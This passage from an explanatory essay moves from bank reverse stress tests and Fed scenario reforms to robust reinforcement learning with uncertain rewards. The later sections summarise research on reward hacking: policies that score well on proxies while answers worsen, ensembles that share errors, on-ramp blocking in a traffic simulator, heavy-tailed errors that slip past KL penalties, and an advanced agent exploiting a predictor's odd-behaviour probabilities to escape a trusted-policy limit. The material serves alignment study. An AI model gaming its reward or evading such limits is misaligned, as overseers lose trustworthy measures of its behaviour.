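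The same algebra gives a reverse stress test, which finds the most plausible way for each bank to fail. If each bank has $8 billion of capital, the loan bank fails most plausibly through an 8-point rise in unemployment with a 4-point fall in rates, at a distance of 4. The bond bank fails most plausibly through a 4-point rise in rates with no change in unemployment, at a distance of 2.3. A supervisor can compare these distances without choosing k, just as the shop could look for the radius at which its profit became unacceptable.

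The method is closely related to the KL set. If the variables are normally distributed and the loss is linear, the worst scenario at distance k is the mean of the worst-case distribution in a KL set with radius k²/2, which is 4.5 here. Breuer and Imre Csiszár made the link explicit in 2013 by searching over distributions within a KL limit instead of over single scenarios, which also removes the need to assume a normal distribution.

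Breuer and his co-authors warned against choosing k so that the region contains the outcome with a fixed probability. For a probability of 99%, k is about 3.0 with two variables and about 6.9 with 28, so adding 26 variables that don't affect the bank would more than double its worst loss.

The search relies on the estimated covariance, so it can miss a new kind of crisis. In the example, a 6-point rise in unemployment and a 3-point rise in rates would cost the bond bank $12 billion. The estimated correlation makes this combination look unusual and puts it at a distance of 4.6, so a search with k = 3 never reaches it. If the correlation were zero, the distance would be 3.4. The data give little basis for choosing between the two distances. Yuen found no clear link between economic growth and government debt yields in American recessions since 1980, and dropped those yields from a measure of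 scenario severity.

A search also covers only the variables in the model. If neither the supervisor nor the bank has a variable for customers withdrawing their deposits in a single day, the search will not find that event at any value of k.

### The rules in late 2026

American scenario design has become more predictable. In 2025 the Fed proposed updating the guides that limit how it sets unemployment and house prices in the hypothetical recession, and adding guides for seven more variables, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The 2026 scenario already followed these guides, with values such as peak market volatility set in or near the most severe third of the allowed range. Six trade associations asked for a milder version, arguing that the scenario feeds directly into binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly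 Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The averaging starts with the 2028 tests. If a bank's projected fall in capital went from 1.6 percentage points one year to 2.8 the next, the average would be 2.2. With dividends of 0.5, the buffer would be about 2.7% instead of 3.3%, and it would take another year to reflect the full increase.

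Publishing everything in advance has drawbacks, as OFHEO's experience shows. A Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo describes a process in which the public comments on any material change to the models before it takes effect. This could slow urgent corrections, although a yearly cycle at least makes updating routine. Fed governor Lisa Cook also warned that banks can adjust to scenarios they have seen beforehand, and asked for additional exploratory ones, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. For example, a bank that knows interest rates will fall in the test has a reason to buy long-term bonds. The supervisor's scenario would then change the portfolios being tested, much as the shop's cautious orders reduced its own demand.

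The Levy Economics Institute mainly objects that interest rates fall in the Fed's model when unemployment rises, so the model cannot produce a recession in which prices keep rising and the Fed keeps rates high. Yet high rates before a test raise the income that banks project, which helped reduce the average projected fall in capital from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, even though projected losses had not fallen.

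In the Bank of England's 2025 scenario, a global supply shock pushes inflation to 10% and the Bank's interest rate to 8%, while unemployment reaches 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%. The European Banking Authority's 2025 test assumed worsening geopolitical tensions and trade barriers, with a recession across the European Union. For 2026 the European Central Bank chose a reverse stress test. It asked each of the 110 banks under its direct supervision to write its own scenario, describing geopolitical events that would cut its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points.

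None of these headline scenarios starts with a collapse in AI-related shares. The Fed's recession scenario comes closest, since a sudden loss of appetite for risk cuts share prices by 58%. But it has a single path for American shares and none for particular industries, so it can't show how a bank that had lent heavily to data-centre builders would fare if the builders' customers stopped spending while the rest of the economy held up.

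## Choosing actions that are good under several candidate reward functions

Bank supervisors know they want a solvent bank, but not which shock is coming. Someone training a software agent can have the opposite problem. They may know fairly well what its actions lead to, yet be unable to write down exactly what counts as a good result. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward. If the reward function omits or misjudges something, training can produce a policy that scores well but produces bad results, which researchers call reward hacking.

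One remedy is to write down several candidate objectives instead of one and pick the policy whose lowest expected reward across the list is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_i\right]$$

Here π is the policy and R₁, R₂ and so on are the candidate reward functions. This is the maximin rule again, but now the distribution of outcomes is fixed and the objective is uncertain.

Suppose the shop's owner leaves the ordering to a manager and trusts the ten records. The manager knows the owner cares about something besides profit but doesn't know what. Under the "waste" objective, each unsold unit counts as a further loss of 5. Under the "service" objective, each unit of demand the shop turns away counts as a loss of 10.

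| Order | Profit | Waste objective | Service objective | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 720 | 680 | 640 | 640 |
| 106 | 732 | 674 | 676 | 674 |
| 115 | 740 | 650 | 710 | 650 |

The manager orders 106 and can promise the owner at least 674 a day under either objective.

### What the list protects

The floor of 674 also holds for many objectives that are not on the list. For a fixed policy, expected reward is linear in the reward function, so a policy that averages at least v under each candidate also averages at least v under every weighted average of the candidates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain rewards and dynamics, treats this linearity as central to its results on rewards. For example, an owner who counts 2.5 for each unsold unit and 5 for each unit of unmet demand has an objective halfway between the two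 candidates, and an order of 106 earns 675 under it. Among all the weighted averages, one of the original candidates always gives the lowest expected reward, as *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives for an ensemble of estimates of how good each action is, so a solver has to check only the candidates on the list.

The floor also holds for any objective that gives every outcome at least as high a reward as one of those averages does. For example, the order of 106 earns 697 for an owner who counts only 3 for each unsold unit and nothing for unmet demand.

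For any other true objective R*, the value of the policy is at least

$$v-\min_{w}\,\max_{o}\left(\sum_i w_i R_i(o)-R^*(o)\right)$$

where o runs over the possible outcomes and the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. The bracket is the amount by which a weighted average overrates an outcome. The shortfall is therefore at most the largest amount by which the nearest average overrates any outcome. It plays the same part as the distance beyond the radius in the bound for Wasserstein sets.

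The guarantee does not cover an owner who applies both full penalties, 5 for each unsold unit and 10 for each unit of unmet demand. Ordering 106 units earns 618 under that objective, 56 less than the manager promised.

The manager could have accounted for this owner by taking the lower of the two rewards for each day and then averaging. On a slow day the waste objective is lower, and on a busy day the service objective is lower, so the daily minimum subtracts both penalties. The best order is then 110, with a floor of 630. This version is more cautious because it lets the opponent switch objectives from day to day. Much of the experimental work below uses it, so "worst case" may mean different things in different papers.

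*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) proves that when the set of rewards is convex, it makes no difference whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. The maximin policy is therefore also a best policy for the least favourable average of the rewards. For the shop, that average gives the waste objective a weight of 6/7, and every order from 100 to 110 then earns about 674.

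The best policy may have to randomize. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the worst-case return is proportional to the smaller of the probabilities of two actions. Always taking the same action gives a worst-case return of zero, while taking each with probability one half guarantees half of the maximum return.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set of candidate reward functions is large enough, because no policy can satisfy both a reward function and its reverse. In its two-state example, each of the two candidates rewards being in a different state. The best an agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either candidate.

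### No sample and no common scale

The shop could size its ambiguity set from data because its ten records came from the true distribution. There is often no such sample of the true objective. People can rate outcomes they have seen, but a trained policy may reach outcomes nobody has rated, and reward hacking tends to happen there. Designers therefore usually choose the length and variety of the list of candidate reward functions by judgement, without a confidence level.

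Rewards also have no natural zero or unit. Suppose plan C scores 10 and 4 on two candidates, and plan D scores 6 on both. Maximin picks D. Subtracting 5 from every score on the first candidate doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but C now scores 5 and 4, D scores 1 and 6, and maximin picks C. Averaging and minimax regret pick C both times because they depend only on differences between plans. But multiplying the second candidate's original scores by 3 makes both of them switch to D.

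Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, warn that maximin's choice can depend on where each reward function's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If every candidate happens to give one of two actions a reward of zero, maximin picks that action unless every candidate prefers the other. They suggest measuring rewards from a reference point, such as the starting state or typical behaviour during training.

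The problem also arises in practice with learned rewards. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to the same question, or prompt. The standard training method uses only the difference between the two scores, so two models can agree on every comparison while their scores for a given prompt differ by an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum of the two models' scores is then meaningless. They fix this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

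### A harm that no candidate counts

A shared blind spot is something that matters to the true objective but that every candidate reward function ignores or gets wrong in the same direction. Suppose three candidates score two plans, and each plan's true value is the average of its three scores minus the harm that none of them measures.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Lowest score | Unmeasured harm | True value |
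|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan B | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 10 | −1.5 |

Maximin picks plan B and certifies a value of 8. The weighted average closest to the true objective is candidate 2 itself, which overrates plan B by 9.5. Subtracting this error gives a guarantee of 8 − 9.5 = −1.5, which is the plan's true value. The bound is correct, but computing it requires knowing about the harm.

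Disagreement between the candidates would not reveal the harm either, because their scores for plan B differ by at most 1. Adding a hundred more candidates that ignore the harm and score plan B between 8 and 9 would not change the choice or the certificate. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test had the same weakness, since making its hypothetical recession deeper would not have tested banks against rising interest rates.

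Adding a fourth candidate that penalizes the harm, even lightly, can change the choice. If it equals candidate 2 minus w times the harm, plan B scores 8 − 10w, plan A still scores 6, and maximin switches to plan A once w exceeds 0.2. The true weight is 1, so the person writing the list can underestimate the harm's weight by a factor of nearly five and still get the right plan, if they think to include the harm.

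### Inferring the candidates from a designer's reward

Much of the current work on this problem grew out of *Inverse Reward Design*. The paper treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants in the situations they had in mind when writing it, and as only weak evidence about other situations. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value.

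Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by the designer's true objective. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true objectives. Because the training environment has no lava, a reward that penalizes lava heavily would produce the same behaviour there as Alice's, so the two are equally likely under the posterior. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them.

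They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. A robot that took Alice's reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used the posterior avoided it. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, none of which directly indicated the terrain. The robot using the posterior still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the familiar terrain, because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava square as the target.

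In planning, taking the minimum over the sampled reward functions separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because a single sampled function rarely penalized every dangerous terrain. Of the three reference points tried for zero reward, average behaviour in training worked best.

The paper acknowledges two limits of the method. The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and the method depends on the prior including something close to the true reward. The robot could avoid the lava that Alice had forgotten because its sensor readings distinguished lava from grass and the prior allowed a penalty on that difference. If the robot had described terrain only by its colour values, there might have been no linear reward that matched what Alice wanted, and all the candidate rewards could have failed to penalize lava.

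Later versions use the posterior differently. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot plans with the posterior mean. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot ask the designer questions. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot again avoids actions whose reward is uncertain, for instance by planning for the worst of the sampled reward functions.

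### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises on a larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model is trained to score highly on a reward model. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers can instead train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores, treating each model as a candidate reward function.

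Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) argued early on for the worst-case rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and used its judgements to train five small models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at roughly that rate. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

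When the system drew up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, every ensemble rule beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to worse answers as the number of draws grew, while taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement did not. Under reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence from the starting model removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

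Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained networks, with five rounds of fine-tuning on each. On a summarization task they measured how often the chosen summary beat the starting model's, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share that beat the starting model |
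|---|---|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The ensembles helped, and more varied members helped more. But the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine the scores, and the minimum was generally inferior. The researchers also found five habits that training amplified despite the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data contained lists, but about half of the assistant's answers did after training. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote very short summaries and left out the numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these answers high scores, so no rule for combining the scores could have prevented these habits.

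Their explanation is that the members of an ensemble disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction further from that data, where optimization moves the answers.

### What newer ensembles have and have not fixed

Combining models from different families does not always keep the reward aligned with accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding each solution according to how strongly four models from different developers judged it to be correct. The ensemble reward was smoother than that of a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

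Measurements of how often evaluators err together help to explain this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten language-model judges carry as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower figure in its title. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is

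$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

where J is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges worth 3.51 imply a correlation of about 0.21. If every further judge were correlated with the rest to the same degree, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the judges. For any set of judges and any pattern of errors, raising an answer's true quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores of 9, 8 and 8.5 for plan B are therefore equally consistent with a true value of 8.5 and one of −1.5. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a check of whether the answer is right, can distinguish the two.

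They also bound how much the chosen answer's score overstates its quality. The bound grows with the spread of the judges' average error and, slowly, with the number of answers searched. Averaging reduces errors specific to individual judges but not the errors they share, and searching more answers makes it more likely that the chosen one scores high because of those shared errors.

One experiment compared six rules for combining the scores of five judges on 120 mathematics problems. For each problem, each rule picked the best of 32 answers from a small model. Taking the minimum score picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean and 7.5% for the best single judge. No rule differed reliably from the mean. Using five judges beat using one by 2.8 percentage points on average. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have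 missed a modest difference between the rules.

The evidence so far supports using an ensemble of reward functions, preferably a varied one. When the members share errors, there is little reason to expect taking the minimum of their rewards to work better than taking the mean. Coste's result for noisy labels is the main exception.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A list of trained reward models contains only the errors those models make. Defining the set by a property instead lets it include reward functions nobody has thought of. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy, the reward function the designer wrote. It assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the situations the trusted policy meets. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for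 short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize average speed makes cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves everyone else stuck.

The correlation puts no limit on how wrong the proxy can be where the trusted policy rarely goes. The remedy is therefore to stay near the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement, which falls as the new policy moves away. They measure the distance by the χ² divergence,

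$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0}\right)^2\right]-1$$

where μ₀ and μ_π describe how often the trusted and new policies reach each combination of situation and action.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a maximin problem over every reward with the required correlation. They fix the scale by giving each reward a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the trusted policy. The worst case then has an explicit formula:

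$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

Here m is the number of standard deviations by which the new policy's average proxy reward exceeds the trusted policy's. The first term is the part of the improvement that carries over to the true reward, and the second is the most that the unknown part of the true reward can subtract from it.

The new policy is sure to beat the trusted one when the formula is positive, which requires χ² < m²/(1 − r²). The smallest possible χ² is m². With a correlation of 0.9, the divergence can be up to 5.3 times this minimum, but with a correlation of 0.4 it can be only 1.19 times the minimum. A weak proxy therefore supports a guarantee only for policies whose divergence from the trusted one is close to the minimum.

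Laidlaw and colleagues tested limits of this kind in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. In the last two columns, the KL limit restricts the choice of action in each situation, and the χ² limit also restricts which situations are reached.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, KL limit | Proxy, χ² limit | Trained on true reward |
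|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a limit gave worse results than the trusted policy in every environment. The KL limit on actions failed for insulin because slightly smaller doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels, though each dose looks normal on its own. The chatbot takes only one step, so there the two limits differ only in the divergence. The figures are for the limit strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not observe. In the pandemic simulator, even the limited policy achieved little of what training on the true reward did,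 because it had to stay close to a mediocre trusted policy.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one on the same five environments. Their policies had better worst-case rewards and roughly similar true rewards. In the chatbot test they also tried an ensemble of reward models, which improved only a little on the trusted policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their method. This is direct evidence that a set defined by correlation can protect better than a list of trained models. But the comparison partly favours their method, since the worst-case reward is what it optimizes, and their evaluation leaves out episodes that reach situations the trusted policy never visits.

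One variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which gives a smaller set and a worst case that people can interpret. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy counts infections and the strictness of restrictions, while the true reward also counts political cost. When the evaluation used features that the proxy had left out, this variant lost much of its advantage, while the general version was hardly affected. The extra structure made the method less cautious by excluding from the set objectives that turned out to matter.

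Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled method for choosing r. This is partly because the correlation involves the true reward, which the designer cannot observe. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

### When staying close is not enough

Limiting the distance from a trusted policy protects against harms that nobody has listed, as long as the trusted policy seldom causes them. Suppose the trusted policy picks plan B one day in 100, and the new policy may pick each plan at most ten times as often. Then the new policy picks plan B at most one day in ten, and its average true reward is at least 5.25, even though all three candidate reward functions favour plan B.

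The protection depends on how the limit measures distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the KL penalty that language model developers commonly use. If very large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare, a weaker penalty leads to better results. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Such a policy gives a tiny probability to answers with enormous reward errors, which adds little KL divergence but raises the average reward a lot. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they expect future ones may not.

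The trusted policy may also be less trustworthy than it looks. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that for language models it is usually a prediction of what people would write. A good predictor has to give some probability to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because it cannot rule out that a person would behave that way. An advanced agent could find such situations and behave strangely there with little penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The paper proves a version of this for an idealized predictor, and an experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

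### Averaging, maximin or regret

A decision maker who keeps several candidate reward functions still has to choose a rule for combining them. The table shows how much these rules differ in the four-candidate version of the blind-spot example. It lists the weight that candidate 4 must put on the harm before each rule switches to plan A.

| Rule | Switches to plan A when w exceeds |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.2 |
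| Minimax regret | 0.5 |
| Equal average of the four | 0.95 |

**Averaging** suits someone who can estimate how likely each candidate is. If the harm is real with probability p, plan B is worth 8.5 − 10p on average, so it is the better choice when p is below 25%. Maximin would give up 2.5 to avoid a harm that may be very unlikely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives another argument for averaging learned rewards. If a proxy is close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, most of the gain from training on the proxy carries over, and the paper derives how fast an ensemble average approaches the true reward. This argument holds only to the extent that the errors in the learned rewards cancel.

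Averaging is also sensitive to near-duplicates, because each variation of an idea adds to that idea's weight. With w = 1, plan B averages 5.875 over the four candidates, so plan A wins. Adding a copy of candidate 3 raises plan B's average to 6.4 and makes plan B the winner, although the copy contains no new information.

Under **maximin**, duplicate candidates have no effect, and a low score from a single candidate can rule out a plan. This is the best argument for maximin when a mistake would be irreversible and the candidates came from people with different concerns. But it also means that one careless candidate can determine the choice. If a candidate scores plan A at 1.1 and plan B at 1.0, and every other candidate scores both plans higher, maximin picks A even if all the others score B far above A.

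**Minimax regret** corrects for this by comparing each plan with the best plan under the same candidate, so the careless candidate could contribute a regret of only 0.1. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) explains that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. This guarantee extends to weighted averages of the candidates, because regret is a convex function of the reward. It doesn't extend to objectives that assign higher rewards than the candidates do, since a higher reward for some outcome may raise the best achievable value by more than it raises the value of the chosen policy.

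A related result concerns uncertain situations with a known objective. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a simulated mouse to find cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training can produce a mouse that runs to the corner instead, because layouts that expose the mistake are too rare to have much effect on average reward. The researchers prove that training to minimize the largest regret over layouts rules this out. In their experiments, agents trained with current regret-based methods still sometimes made the mistake, but less often. Maximin training can fail if some layouts offer little reward even to the best policy, because the worst-case reward is then low whichever goal the mouse has learned. The proof assumes that the training signal is correct in the rare layouts, so it doesn't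 help a designer who is unsure of the objective itself.

Regret is also a good guide to which questions to ask the user. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each combination of situation and action. They then ask the user "is this reward at least b?", each time about the combination whose uncertainty matters most to the current policy or its strongest alternative. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left about two-thirds of the original uncertainty unresolved, because most of it did not affect the choice of policy.

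In a larger problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret method asked about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards and brought the regret almost to zero after 200 questions. The same questioning strategy with maximin asked about 68% of them and ended with worse policies. The users answered without error, and the questions covered only rewards already on the list, so a harm missing from the list would never come up.
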